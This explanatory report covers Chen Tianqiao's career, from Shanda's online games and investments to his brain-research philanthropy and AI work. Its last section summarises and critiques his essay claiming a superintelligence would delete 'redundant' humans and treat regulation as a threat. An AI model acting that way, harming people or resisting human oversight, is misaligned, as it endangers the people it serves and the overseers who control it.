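# Chen Tianqiao: from online games to brain research and artificial intelligence

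## How did Chen Tianqiao build Shanda, and how did it become an investment firm?

Chen Tianqiao (陈天桥, born in 1973) is a Chinese businessman who founded Shanda, which led China's online games industry in the early 2000s. He now runs it as a private investment group. He and his wife, Chrissy Luo, also fund brain research. People interested in artificial intelligence now read him because he owns an AI company, MiroMind, and writes essays on what general intelligence is and how people should live with machines more intelligent than they are. He has committed US$2 billion of Shanda's money to artificial intelligence, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese billionaire overhauls AI startup after warning on Manus*.

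### A licence for a Korean game

Chen studied economics at Fudan University in Shanghai and finished a year early. He joined the Lujiazui Group, a state-owned property developer, where he became secretary to the chairman. In 1998 he moved to Kinghing Trust & Investment. He resigned in 1999 and founded Shanda that December with Luo and his younger brother, Chen Danian. The web portal China.com invested US$3 million, according to a Chinese profile, 财通社's *润走美国成大地主，中国前首富回上海买楼了* (2026). Shanda began with online cartoons and a virtual community. Then the dot-com crash reached China, and in 2001 Chen gave up the community and spent US$300,000, the last of the start-up money, on the Chinese rights to the South Korean game Legend of Mir II.

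Mir II is a massively multiplayer online role-playing game, in which thousands of people share a fantasy world hosted on the operator's servers and build up their characters over months. Shanda launched it in November 2001, according to the *Form F-1 Registration Statement* (2009) that its games business, Shanda Games, filed to sell shares. The game turned a profit within about two months. 财通社 reports that it had 70 percent of the Chinese market after a year and made a profit of 800 million yuan in 2002. That profit figure cannot be right, because Shanda's entire revenue in 2003 was 633 million yuan, according to China Daily's *Online game operator in the money* (2005).

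The harder problem was collecting the money. In 1999 only 2.5 percent of Chinese households owned a computer, according to Shanda's *It Started with a Game*, and fewer than one person in a hundred had access to a bank card. People played in internet cafés and paid in cash. So Shanda sold prepaid cards, which players bought over the counter and used to add playing time to their accounts. By the spring of 2004 some 317,000 shops and stalls sold the cards, and 40 percent of them, or about 127,000, were inside internet cafés, according to FinanceAsia's *Shanda launches roadshows*. Shanda now says it "built" a network of more than 200,000 cafés, which probably means it signed them up rather than opened them. A rival with a better game still had to find a way to get paid, and investment specialists told FinanceAsia that the card network was one of the strongest reasons to buy the shares.

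Shanda was vulnerable because it did not own its hit game. It licensed the game from Actoz Soft, a Korean distributor, in return for 27 percent of the game's operating revenue. Eastday's *Online-game contract prolonged* (2003) describes how that arrangement broke down. Actoz complained that it had received nothing since August 2002. Shanda accused Actoz of deliberately releasing the game's source code, which let other operators open copycat servers and take Shanda's players. Actoz replied that Shanda had falsified its accounts to reduce the royalty. The two companies settled in August 2003. Shanda agreed to pay about US$15 million in back royalties and kept the game for two more years.

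Two months later Shanda released its own role-playing game, The World of Legend, or Woool. Actoz and Wemade, the Korean studio behind Mir II, considered it a copy of that game and brought claims for copyright infringement. Shanda meanwhile bought shares in Actoz, and held 38 percent of the company by the end of 2005. The dispute over Woool ended in February 2007, when the Korean companies recognised Shanda's copyright in Woool and Shanda recognised theirs in Mir II.

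### The Nasdaq listing

Shanda went public in New York in May 2004. It had planned to sell 17.5 million American depositary shares (certificates through which US investors hold foreign stock) at US$13 to US$15 each. While its managers were meeting investors, the shares of comparable companies fell by a quarter or more, and Shanda cut both the number of shares and the price, as FinanceAsia's *Shanda survives market turmoil (just)* reported. According to Liu (2004), in *Shanda plans NASDAQ listing*, Shanda offered 9.6 million shares at US$11, and existing shareholders, mainly a venture capital arm of the Japanese group SoftBank, offered another 4.2 million. The offering came to US$152 million before fees, of which about US$106 million went to Shanda.

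Investors changed their minds, and later in 2004 Shanda became the largest Chinese internet company by market value. Revenue for the year more than doubled to 1.37 billion yuan, and net profit was 610 million yuan. In April 2005 the magazine New Fortune ranked Chen, at 31, as the richest person in China, with 15 billion yuan.

### From paid time to free games

Within months of that ranking the business was in trouble. Mir II was four years old and losing players. Shanda's revenue in the last quarter of 2005 fell 16.3 percent from a year earlier, to US$44.7 million, when analysts had expected US$58.4 million, and the shares dropped by as much as 23 percent in after-hours trading, according to Reuters' *Shanda posts loss, shares plunge* (2006). The net loss of 539 million yuan made the business look worse than it was, because nearly all of it came from writing down the stake in Actoz. But a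 competitor, The9, had just reported a more than tenfold rise in profit because of its licence for the American game World of Warcraft.

Chen had already announced that Mir II would be free to play from December 2005, and that Shanda would sell players weapons, clothing and pets inside the game. Until then, players had paid for time. An hourly charge keeps out people with little money and limits how much rich enthusiasts can spend, since they can play only so many hours. Free entry brings in more players, and item sales let the keenest spend as much as they like. Most items in Shanda's games later cost less than US$1.50, but a few cost as much as US$129, according to Shanda Games.

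The model was already common elsewhere in Asia, and Shanda had used a version of it for years in its casual games, which take less time to play. The risk was in applying it to the company's main source of income. Chen acknowledged this in the announcement, saying the change would benefit the company in the long run but "might have a negative impact on the short-term revenues" (quoted in Jenkins, 2005, *Chinese Shanda MMORPGs Opt For Free Play*).

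Shanda's published unaudited results for 2006 and 2008 allow a before-and-after comparison. The figures are net revenue in millions of yuan.

| | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing games | 1,255 | 1,240 | 2,041 | 2,982 |
| Casual games | 403 | 303 | 330 | 441 |
| Other | 238 | 112 | 97 | 146 |
| Total | 1,897 | 1,654 | 2,467 | 3,569 |

Total revenue fell 13 percent in the first year, then more than doubled over the next two. Role-playing games accounted for only 15 million of the 242 million yuan drop in 2006. The rest came from casual games, which had switched long before, and from other products, including a home entertainment device that sold badly. This breakdown does not really support Kiplinger's *Game on at Shanda Interactive*, which attributes the fall to the switch.

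The annual figures hide a slump. Role-playing games brought in only 231 million yuan in the last quarter of 2005, well below that year's quarterly average, and total revenue fell further in the first quarter of 2006, to about 341 million yuan. The 2006 figure is calculated from the South China Morning Post's *Shanda hits jackpot on Sina share sale and free-to-play model* (2007), which put revenue for the first quarter of 2007 at 532 million yuan, up 55.9 percent. Nobody can now tell how much of the slump came from free play and how much from an ageing game.

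Shanda recovered because more people paid for its games. In the last quarter of 2006, its role-playing games had 2.29 million paying accounts, which spent an average of 55.1 yuan a month and brought in 378 million yuan for the quarter. Two years later, average monthly spending had fallen by a tenth to 49.5 yuan, but the number of paying accounts had grown to 5.89 million, and quarterly revenue from these games reached 875 million yuan. New games and a booming market helped, but the plan worked much as Chen had said it would, and item sales became the usual way for Chinese online games to make money.

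### The entertainment company that Tencent overtook

Chen wanted Shanda to supply Chinese homes with games, books, music and film through one system. In 2005 he announced the hardware for it: a handheld player called the EZ Mini, a set-top computer called the EZ Station, and the EZ Pod, a package costing about US$50 that turned an ordinary PC into a home entertainment centre for Shanda's content. Techtaxi's *Major online games firm lays off staff as profits tumble* (2006) estimated from the company's filings that Shanda received less than US$35 for each EZ Pod, and quoted a government-backed consultant who judged the product unsuccessful. Chen continued to defend what he called the "home strategy" and signed up PC makers such as Hewlett Packard to distribute the device, as Carless (2006) reported. But by the end of 2006 sales of the devices were falling and Shanda was cutting its research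 spending on them.

In 2005 Shanda bought about a fifth of Sina, then the most popular Chinese web portal, for some US$230 million and became its largest shareholder. The two companies never combined, so the purchase failed as strategy, but Shanda made a profit on the shares. It began to sell them in late 2006, agreed in February 2007 to sell 4 million to Citigroup for US$129.6 million, and had sold almost all of them by the end of that year. It booked gains on the shares of 67 million yuan in 2006 and 422 million in 2007, compared with operating income of 378 million from all its businesses in 2006.

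Shanda did better in online literature. In 2004 it had bought Qidian, a site where amateur novelists publish in instalments. It added other sites and publishers, and by early 2010 it controlled about 90 percent of China's online reading market. Games still supplied most of the group's revenue in 2009, when Shanda listed its games business separately as Shanda Games in a share sale that raised US$1.04 billion.

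By then the company was losing ground. In 2005 Shanda's revenue was 1,897 million yuan, compared with 1,426 million for Tencent, the owner of the QQ messaging service (Tencent, *Annual Report 2005*). By May 2007 the South China Morning Post was calling Shanda the second-largest online games operator in mainland China. According to the prospectus of Shanda Games, its revenue grew 45 percent in 2008, to US$494 million, while the Chinese market grew 77 percent, to US$2.7 billion, which left the former market leader with around 18 percent. In the last quarter of 2010 its revenue was 13.7 percent lower than a year before (Shanda Games, 2011).

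Tencent's advantage probably lay in QQ, its free messaging program. According to Game Industry Library's summary of the 2005 report, QQ had more than 200 million active users, and Tencent already had its own multiplayer game, QQ Fantasy. Tencent could promote each new game to people who were already logged in, along with their friends. Shanda had to win an audience for each title, and it did not own most of them. Licensed games brought in two thirds of Shanda Games' revenue in 2008, and two games accounted for a large part of the total. The EZ devices can be read as Chen's attempt to gain, by selling equipment, the permanent place in customers' daily lives that Tencent already had through QQ.

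In March 2011, Chen still described Shanda's work over the previous year as an effort to become "a leading interactive entertainment and media group" (Shanda, 2011). Revenue grew 7 percent in 2010, compared with 47 percent in 2009.

### Shanda as an investor

In February 2012 Shanda's shareholders accepted an offer from its three founders, who paid about US$740 million for the stock they did not already own. The deal valued the company at US$2.3 billion. Bloomberg connects the buyout with Chen's failure to hold off Tencent and Alibaba, and Chen has said that panic attacks led him to step back from running the business. After going private, Shanda sold its controlling stake in Shanda Games, completing the sale in November 2014, and Chen resigned as chairman of that company. In 2015 Shanda sold its literature business to Tencent, which merged it with its own.

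With the proceeds Chen bought large minority stakes in American companies, several of them out of favour with other investors. In 2016 Shanda acquired 15 percent of Legg Mason, an asset manager in Baltimore, and a similar share of LendingClub, which arranges loans between individuals online. It also bought 13.8 percent of Community Health Systems, a hospital chain, and raised that to about 22 percent the next year. It was the largest shareholder in all three. Shanda also held 2 percent of the auction house Sotheby's, which it had sold by 2017. Chen became vice-chairman of Legg Mason's board but left late in 2017, when Shanda sold its stake in the company, although according to some accounts it kept a small part. In 2018 Shanda was still the largest shareholder in LendingClub and Community Health Systems.

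At the start of 2017 the group put its net assets at US$8 billion. Chen and his family own the whole group, according to his official biography, the Chen Institute's *Tianqiao Chen*. Its business is now divided into public markets, venture capital, real estate and natural resources. It still invests in China. In 2026 it bought a hotel building in central Shanghai for about 220 million yuan, nearly a third below the reported asking price, according to 财通社.

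### The Oregon timberland

The natural resources are mostly forest, and they brought Chen more attention in the United States than any of his shareholdings. Published accounts disagree on how much land he bought in Oregon and when, but the seller's announcement resolves both points. On 18 February 2015 FNFV (2015), an arm of the insurer Fidelity National Financial, reported that it had closed the sale of about 197,000 acres (some 80,000 hectares) in Klamath and Deschutes Counties to a company called Whitefish Cascade Forest Resources. The price was US$85 million. *Chinese billionaire owns hundreds of thousands of acres of Oregon timberland* (Baumhardt, 2024) reports that Luo registered the company in 2014 and that it took the name Shanda Asset Management in 2017. Some accounts say Chen bought 500,000 acres in Oregon in 2018, but that was a separate purchase in Ontario, Canada.

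Hardly anyone connected the land with Chen until January 2024, when The Land Report, a magazine that ranks American landowners, added him to its list. Its researchers had heard about the Ontario purchase and looked for others. The magazine counted him as the second-largest foreign owner of US land, after the Irving family of Canada, and tabloids described the purchases as a secret Chinese acquisition. Lori Chavez-DeRemer, a Republican who represented part of the area in Congress, said she was "deeply concerned" that a member of the Chinese Communist Party owned forest in her district. She was one of several members who had proposed limits on foreign purchases of land, especially by Chinese buyers.

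Chen joined the Chinese Communist Party at 18. He sat on the national committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the state's political advisory body, from 2008 until he resigned in 2018.

The charge of secrecy is weaker. Shanda Asset Management (2024) replied that before the purchase it had requested a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which examines foreign acquisitions for security risks, and that the committee had found no concerns. O'Keefe (2024), in *Shanda Group Rebuts Tabloid Accusations*, repeated that account in The Land Report. The committee does not publish its reviews, so the claim rests largely on Shanda's word. The sale was public from the day it closed, though the headline of the 2015 announcement identified the buyer by a company name that would have meant nothing to most readers. On the wider worry, Baumhardt cites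 US Department of Agriculture figures that put Chinese owners' share of the country's foreign-held farm and forest land at less than 1 percent.

Chen had been trying to sell part of the forest since 2019, well before the controversy. In January 2025 he put all of it on the market for US$227.75 million, or US$1,152 an acre, compared with the US$430 an acre he had paid (O'Keefe, 2025, *Tianqiao Chen Asking $227 Million for High Cascade Timberland*). As of March 2026 he had not found a buyer.

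## Why did he turn to brain research, and what has his institute funded?

While Shanda was buying shares and forest land, Chen and Luo decided to spend the money they meant to give away on brain research. In 2016 they founded the Tianqiao and Chrissy Chen Institute, which funds work at universities and hospitals and has recently begun to do some research of its own.

### Panic attacks and a change of course

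Chen traces the decision to his health. In 2004, the year Shanda went public, he felt intense chest pain on a flight from Shanghai to Beijing. He went to a hospital after landing, convinced that he was having a heart attack, but the doctors found his heart healthy and told him it was a panic attack. He took medication, recovered and went back to work. A second episode in 2009 was worse and lasted longer. He told an interviewer in the Taipei Times (2017) that he often felt unable to move. He went to Singapore for a break and planned to return to the business, but Luo persuaded him to look for something else. The family settled in Singapore in 2010 and began to withdraw from Shanda.

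The couple took several more years to settle on brain research. Luo said in a *Q&A* with Neuroscience Quarterly that one reason was that she and Chen wanted to know why millions of players reacted in different ways when Shanda changed something in a game. Chen also wanted to know what happens in the brain during a panic attack. He is a Buddhist, and Buddhism teaches that life is suffering. When he explained the Chen Institute's plans to the Chinese edition of the Financial Times, he argued that the brain creates pain. Some soldiers lose an arm in battle and feel nothing, he said, while people who have lost a hand can still feel pain in its fingers. He said that money for schools or a single disease would help one group, whereas everybody has a brain and grows old.

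He also expected brain science to make money. In the same interview he predicted that it would start the next industrial revolution. By 2017 he had backed ElMindA, an Israeli company working on early detection of brain disease.

### The gift to Caltech

In the summer of 2015 Chen unexpectedly emailed Richard Andersen, a neuroscientist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Andersen's team had enabled a quadriplegic patient to lift a cup of beer with a mechanical arm controlled by signals from a chip in his brain. Chen had seen a BBC report about it, Andersen recalls in Caltech Magazine's *Inside Look*. Chen visited Andersen and they talked for an hour and a half. He returned a month later with Luo.

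In December 2016 Caltech announced a US$115 million gift from the couple and the creation of the Tianqiao and Chrissy Chen Institute for Neuroscience at Caltech, which is separate from the couple's own, similarly named organisation. At the same time, Chen said that he and Luo were dedicating "an initial one billion dollars" to brain research. Some later accounts confuse the two sums. Schneider, in *How The Richest Chinese Donate Their Billions*, writes that the whole billion went to Caltech.

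Part of the US$115 million went into an endowment, which Caltech's leadership can use to start new lines of research and support early-career scientists. The rest helped pay for a US$200 million building. Caltech bore most of the construction cost and supplies operating funds, according to Inside Philanthropy's *China’s Rising Philanthropy Presents the Next Big Brain Science Donor* (2016). The building has five storeys and 150,000 square feet (about 14,000 square metres) of space, according to the Chen Institute's *Endurance, Change and Vision*. It is named after the couple, although Chen later said that getting one's name on a building is very easy and that he and Luo wanted more for their money.

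David Anderson, a biologist, became director of the Caltech institute, which began with five centres.

| Centre | First head | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-Machine Interface | Richard Andersen | Devices that read a person's intentions from the brain, or stimulate it to restore sensation |
| Social and Decision Neuroscience | Colin Camerer | How people make decisions and deal with one another |
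| Systems Neuroscience | Doris Tsao | How large groups of neurons produce perception, memory and emotion |
| Molecular and Cellular Neuroscience | Viviana Gradinaru | The brain's anatomy and development, and how neurons communicate |
| Brain Imaging | John O'Doherty | Detailed measurement of the working brain |

The Chens' gift created the first four. The imaging centre dates from 2003, when the foundation of Intel co-founder Gordon Moore paid for it.

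### What the money has produced

The mechanical arm, the result people most often connect with the gift, came before it. Two later pieces of work from Andersen's centre are more likely to have resulted from the gift.

One concerns touch. A paralysed person who moves a robotic hand by thought cannot feel what it is holding. Caltech's announcement listed artificial sensation among the centre's aims. By 2019 Andersen had stimulated a patient's nerves and made him feel as if something were crawling on the back of his hand, according to the Chinese profile of Chen that Schneider published in translation.

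The other is a way of reading the brain with ultrasound. The usual interface records from electrodes that surgeons push into brain tissue. Ultrasound can instead follow the small changes in blood flow that accompany the activity of neurons, so nothing has to enter the tissue. *The Chen couple or geopolitical philanthropy of the 21st century* (Belot, 2025) reports that Andersen, who developed the method with the French researcher Mickael Tanter, gives it as an example of work on which the Chens' money saved time. This modest claim is probably about right, since his laboratory was already among the leaders in brain-machine interfaces before Chen wrote to him. The gift most likely sped up work that the laboratory could have done without it.

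The same goes for many of the honours in the Chen Institute's *2024 Annual Report*. That year Joe Parker, a biologist at Caltech, received a US$800,000 MacArthur Fellowship, and three researchers connected with the Caltech institute shared in a grant from the US National Institutes of Health. They are excellent scientists whom other funders were evidently willing to support.

### The dispute over the gift

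Chinese scientists made much the same point as soon as Caltech announced the donation, which was one of the largest by a Chinese donor to a university, according to Caixin's *China Philanthropist Donates $115 Million to Caltech* (2016). Rao Yi, who led life sciences at Peking University, called the choice a mistake because Caltech was already strong in the field, while Chinese research was growing and needed money more. Chen Yelin, a researcher at the Shanghai Institute of Organic Chemistry, argued that another US$115 million would change little in the United States.

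China Development Brief's *Chinese billionaire’s investment in Caltech disappoints Chinese scientists* collected reactions to the gift. Qiu Zilong, of the Institute of Neuroscience in Shanghai, said that projects at the Chinese Academy of Sciences received at most US$2 million each and that some needed only US$50,000. The Caltech gift could therefore have paid for more than fifty of the academy's largest projects. Qiu was disappointed, but he considered the donation a private matter and hoped that the debate would lead to a better funding system in China. Hu Ji, of ShanghaiTech University, disagreed with the gift's critics, saying that China also benefits from American advances in medicine.

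Chen responded in 2017 by comparing the gift to passing a football to the player nearest the goal, and said that donations to neuroscience have no borders. He added that the "lack of funds for Chinese neuroscience is not my fault", according to China Development Brief's *Chen Tianqiao responds to criticism for his donation to Caltech*. The football comparison explains why he chose a strong institution, but it does not address Chen Yelin's objection that a strong and rich institution gains least from each extra dollar.

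A better defence is that Chinese universities were hard to give to. Experts quoted in Yan's *Chinese universities lagging in race for donations* said donors hesitated because the universities had unsound fundraising systems and were not open about how they used the money. Several of the scientists who hoped for more Chinese funding conceded that the United States had a more mature system for private donors.

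### Hospitals and brain implants in Shanghai

About six months after that reply, the Chen Institute announced its first donation in China. It promised 500 million yuan, starting with 50 million, to a new institute for brain disease at Fudan University's Huashan Hospital. Chen became chairman of the trustees, and the neurosurgeon Mao Ying became director. Ten of the hospital's leading doctors formed the first research group to work on brain tumours, Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease and depression. The new institute opened in April 2018, and Shanghai Mental Health Center later joined it.

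The order of events suggests that the criticism had some effect, but Chen presents the two gifts as parts of one plan. In his view, the United States leads in basic research, while China has so many patients that its doctors gain unusual clinical experience. Huashan's figures support his point about China, as its neurology department was treating more than 450,000 patients a year.

Two laboratories followed in Shanghai. One opened in October 2020 under Mao and works on sleep and on brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), the devices that Andersen builds. The other opened at the Mental Health Center in July 2021 and uses AI to diagnose and treat mental illness. In December 2024 the Chen Institute held a joint meeting in Shanghai with the BCI Society, the field's professional association. It was the first time in the conference's 25-year history that it had come to Asia.

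Chen has also bought into companies that make such devices. Around 2021 he invested in NeuroXess, a Chinese company whose interface goes inside the skull, as Neuralink's does. He was an early investor in Synchron, an American company, and in 2025 a patient with the paralysing disease ALS used its device to control an iPad by thought. *Entrepreneur Chen Tianqiao and Tsinghua AI Expert Launch Open-Source AGI Startup* (zhangxinyue, 2025) wrongly calls Synchron's technology non-invasive. Doctors implant the device through a blood vessel, which spares the brain tissue but is still an invasive procedure. These investments do not count towards the couple's giving, although a spokesman describes charity and investment as two parts of one strategy.

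Anthony Spires, a sociologist at the University of Melbourne, told Belot that people may doubt whether even a sincere donor can resist pressure from the Chinese government, and asked what happens to the data. The spokesman replied that the American and Chinese organisations keep their activities separate. Andersen described his contact with Shanghai as colleagues talking informally about science.

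### How much of the billion has been spent

Chen said in March 2017 that he planned to give US$100 million a year to neuroscience, which would use up the billion in ten years. The gifts of known size suggest a slower pace. The largest is US$115 million to Caltech. The 500 million yuan for Huashan was worth US$72.9 million in 2018, according to Bloomberg News' *A Chinese Billionaire Is Using His Fortune to Unlock the Human Brain*. In May 2025 the couple gave Fudan University 50 million yuan, about US$7 million, for research on long-term memory in people and machines.

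Together these three gifts come to about US$195 million, or a fifth of the pledge. Less than that is documented as paid. In 2017 the Taipei Times described the Caltech money as already given, but the Huashan announcement specifies only the first 50 million yuan. Counting only that instalment for Huashan, the total is about US$129 million.

Actual spending must be higher, because the Chen Institute has supported more than 500 scientific meetings since 2017 and also runs laboratories, courses and fellowships. But "committed US$1 billion" is a statement of intention, and the evidence does not show that Chen has given away that much.

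### From brain research to AI

Chen wanted to deal with scientists directly from the start. In 2017 he spoke of founding a "Chen University" in the United States, where neuroscientists would work alongside philosophers and theologians. By 2019 the plan had become a programme for 300 to 400 young researchers a year, with Chen and Luo interviewing the finalists themselves. By then he had met more than 300 scientists and asked each for at least two hours of their time.

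The programme that emerged, the Chen Scholars scheme, is much smaller. It began in 2023 and supports doctors who also do research at Massachusetts General Hospital, the University of California, San Francisco, and the Mayo Clinic. It listed 17 scholars in 2024 and 26 in 2025. Most apply AI to medicine. For example, Brian Edlow looks for signs of consciousness in patients with severe brain injuries, and Rima Arnaout tries to improve the detection of heart defects before birth. The scholars at Massachusetts General published 43 papers in 2025 and won US$15.8 million in new grants, according to the Chen Institute's *2025 Annual Report* (2025). Those totals cover all the group's work, so they do not measure the scheme's contribution.

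In 2024 the Chen Institute and the journal Science created a prize for young scientists who use AI in their research. Applicants submit a 1,000-word essay, and the journal's editors choose the winners. The first grand prize, US$30,000, went to Zhuoran Qiao of the company Chai Discovery for a model of how proteins fold, move and bind to other molecules. Two finalists received US$10,000 each. Aditya Nair had used AI to find patterns in brain activity that encode emotional states, and Alizée Roobaert had mapped how coastal waters absorb carbon dioxide.

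The Chen Institute had also started to build AI itself. In October 2024 its team came first on GAIA, which tests AI assistants on questions that require several steps and the use of tools. The team's system, OMNE, combines several AI agents with a long-term memory. It answered 40.53 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 15 percent for GPT-4 with plug-ins. The team credited the memory and a design inspired by columns of cells in the human cortex. The ranking compared whole systems, so it cannot show whether OMNE did better because of its resemblance to a brain.

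The Chen Institute made the new direction public at a symposium in San Francisco on 27 and 28 October 2025, which it organised with the computing college of the University of California, Berkeley. More than 400 people came. Luo said the purpose was to bring together people who use AI to make discoveries, since a prize could reward only a few of them. The speakers included the Nobel laureates in chemistry Jennifer Doudna, David Baker and Omar Yaghi, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

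Yaghi said his students had assembled a research group of ChatGPT agents that planned experiments and programmed a robot to run them. In two weeks the group crystallised a difficult material that captures carbon dioxide, a task he thought would take a person two or three years. Doudna was more cautious, saying that biologists still do not know what many essential genes do even in the simplest bacteria, and that AI models will not fundamentally improve in this area without larger and better datasets.

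Chen closed the meeting with a speech on "discoverative" intelligence, his term for AI that makes discoveries. He promised more than US$1 billion for computing power, which the Chen Institute counts as separate from the 2016 pledge. He also offered doctoral students and postdocs the chance to run laboratories under their own names. The Chen Institute's *Serial Entrepreneur Tianqiao Chen Presents Vision for Discoverative Intelligence at AIAS 2025* includes warm endorsements from several speakers. Two of them were hardly independent, since David Anderson holds a Caltech chair created by the Chens' gift and Jennifer Chayes is dean of the Berkeley college that co-organised the event.

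In December 2025 the Chen Institute opened the Spiking Intelligence Lab under Li Guoqi. The lab studies spiking neural networks, in which artificial neurons exchange brief pulses, roughly as nerve cells do, and send nothing in between. The annual report calls this a step in the move to in-house research. The same report includes MiroMind, Chen's AI company, among the year's highlights, so his philanthropy has become harder to separate from his business.

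The Chen Institute still supports neuroscience, but much of that work now involves AI as well. AI is the theme of its fourth conference with Boston University on the brain in everyday life. The first San Francisco symposium led to a volume of 24 papers in April 2026, and the institute scheduled a second, one day longer, for 5 to 7 November, according to the institute's *AIAS+ 2026 Brings Leading Scientists to San Francisco* (2026).

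## What does he argue about AI and humanity's future?

Chen presented his main idea about AI in October 2025 in "The Intelligence That Can Discover", the speech that closed the San Francisco symposium. *Tianqiao Chen Unveils Vision of "Discoverative Intelligence" to Redefine AGI* (Zhang, 2025) includes the full text. Since then he has written about superintelligence, companies, schools and the Book of Genesis, partly on a personal blog, ChenNative.ai. The essays are bold and not always consistent with one another.

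### Discovery as the test of intelligence

Chen thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, is the wrong goal. He argues that the human body has barely changed since our species appeared, and that people have since evolved by inventing things, such as making clothes instead of growing new skin, and building cars to outrun cheetahs. If discovery drives human evolution, he reasons, AI is most valuable when it helps people find out what they do not know, and doing existing jobs faster or more cheaply matters much less.

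He therefore defines AGI by the ability to discover. A system with "discoverative intelligence" would pose its own problems, build theories that experiments can test, and correct its understanding when a hypothesis fails. Chen does not count it as discovery when current models find a new molecule, because he thinks they have only found another example that fits patterns they had already learned. He calls this "extrapolation within a search space".

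Chen says his standard is better than a vague one such as consciousness because people can observe a discovery. That is an advantage, but he loses much of it by excluding the molecules. If two systems produced the same molecule, he would credit only the one that understood why it works. An observer would then have to judge how each system reached its result, which is far harder than checking the result. The benchmark he has promised would have to solve this problem.

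Chen wants a machine that can choose the question itself, but some of the scientists who praised the term at the symposium seem to have meant something more modest. In Shanda's press release on the speech, Jennifer Chayes describes a combination of generative AI, large-scale experiments and "human-guided creativity", and John Hennessy talks about using AI to speed up discovery.

### Scale and structure

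Chen distinguishes two ways to build such a machine. The scaling path expands what already works by adding data, computing power and parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The structure path copies the way the brain operates over time. He says any system that manages information over time needs five capabilities, all of which he finds missing or weak in current models.

| Capability | What Chen means by it | What he finds missing |
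|---|---|---|
| Neural dynamics | Activity that goes on without input, as in an idle brain | A model stops when it finishes an answer and starts the next one from zero |
| Long-term memory | Storage that accumulates experience and forgets selectively | A model remembers only the text in its current session |
| Causal reasoning | Working out mechanisms, so that conclusions hold in new conditions | Models learn which things occur together and fail when conditions change |
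| World model | One internal simulation that combines perception, memory and prediction | Models handle several kinds of data but have no unified picture of reality |
| Metacognition and intrinsic motivation | Awareness of one's own uncertainty, and curiosity | Models wait for instructions |

He calls a system with all five Structured Temporal Intelligence (STI).

The points about memory and continuity are fair for a model answering one question, but less so for AI agents, which can work for long periods, write notes and read them back later. The Chen Institute's own OMNE system had a long-term memory of this general kind. Chen wants a system that itself keeps changing as it gains experience, but he does not say why notes and files could never be enough.

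He accepts that the two paths work together. "Structure is the steering wheel; scale is the engine," he told the symposium. But he believes engineers must build the five capabilities before a machine can make discoveries, rather than expect them to emerge once models are large enough.

His main evidence is the brain, which has all five capabilities and makes discoveries. This shows that a system with these capabilities can discover things, but not that a system needs them to do so, just as birds do not prove that a flying machine must flap its wings. Chen also makes an exception to his own rule. He expects curiosity to arise without being programmed when long-term memory and causal reasoning come together in a world model. If curiosity can emerge this way, he needs to explain why causal reasoning could not emerge from scale, and he does not do so in the speech.

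### Has scaling reached its ceiling?

Chen uses current AI heavily and enjoys it. He told Caixin in *Gaming Tycoon Chen Tianqiao on His $1 Billion Bet* (2025) that AI was almost the only partner, apart from his wife, with whom he could discuss ideas at length. But in the speech he said that the success of scaling had made its limits clear, and that data and computing power alone could not produce "true understanding and discovery".

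There was already evidence against this when he spoke. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and rewrite programs while an automatic test scores each version and keeps the best. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method of the same kind, which applies a 1969 technique of the mathematician Volker Strassen twice. The models could not have copied the new method from their training data, because nobody had published it. Chen says that models handle causes and other known relationships only as statistics of language "within a known range", but here they helped to find something outside that range.

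AlphaEvolve only searched within fixed rules, and Chen could reply that this does not count as discovery. But mathematicians also work within fixed rules when they look for a proof, so by that standard mathematics would contain no discoveries.

Experimental science is a better test of Chen's claim, because researchers have to decide what to try next. At the same symposium, Omar Yaghi described how his ChatGPT agents had planned the experiments that crystallised a difficult material. If the agents used earlier results to choose later experiments, they did something close to what Chen means by correcting one's understanding through contact with the world.

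AlphaEvolve's method shows that current AI can do more than rearrange what people already know, but it does not show that AI meets Chen's whole standard. People set the task for both AlphaEvolve and Yaghi's agents, and neither result shows a machine deciding for itself which question matters or producing a new theory of some part of nature. In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, a survey of systems that automate research, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) expect people to remain central to framing problems and to critical judgment. They also rank systems by how much of each stage of research the systems can do without help, which is more useful than Chen's single division between discovery and everything else.

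Chen may still be right that scale alone is not enough, since AlphaEvolve combined language models with a program that tested their attempts. But his larger claim was that engineers must first build the five brain-like capabilities, and there is no sign that AlphaEvolve needed all five.

His company has offered different evidence. Sun (2026) presented a 30-billion-parameter model from MiroMind as a challenge to the whole idea of scaling. But a good small model shows only that performance depends on more than size, and it isn't evidence of where large models will stop improving.

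### The case for entanglement

In December 2025 Chen turned to what people should do when AI surpasses them. Zhang (2025), in *Humanity Must Entangle With Superintelligence to Survive, Argues Tianqiao Chen*, published the essay in full. Its title is "Ontological Entanglement in the Silicon Age". Chen calls the coming superintelligence "God", by which he means a mind far beyond all of humanity combined. He reaches his conclusion by ruling out the alternatives:

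1. AI will certainly surpass people in computing power, logic and "creative recombination".
2. People cannot then live as its pets. Owners keep pets because they have emotional needs, whereas a machine that seeks only order and efficiency would treat idle humans as redundant and delete them.
3. Nobody can stop the development of AI, because any country or company that hesitates hands the lead to another.
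4. Fighting or regulating a superintelligence is suicidal, because the machine would then see humanity as an obstacle.
5. The only choice left is to build human will into the machine itself.

No published critic seems to have examined this argument in detail, so the objections below are this report's own, and Chen has not had a chance to answer them.

Chen's certainty in the first step is surprising, because seven weeks earlier he had said that the dominant method had a ceiling. He may expect the structure path to succeed, or he may think that "recombination" falls short of discovery, but he does not say which in the essay.

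The step about pets is the weakest. Chen assumes that a superintelligence will pursue "extreme entropy reduction", meaning as much order as possible, but gives no reason why it would. A machine's goals depend on how people train it. His own solution, entanglement, works only if engineers can train the machine to have a strong aversion to human suffering. If they can do that, they can presumably also make it care about people who produce nothing useful.

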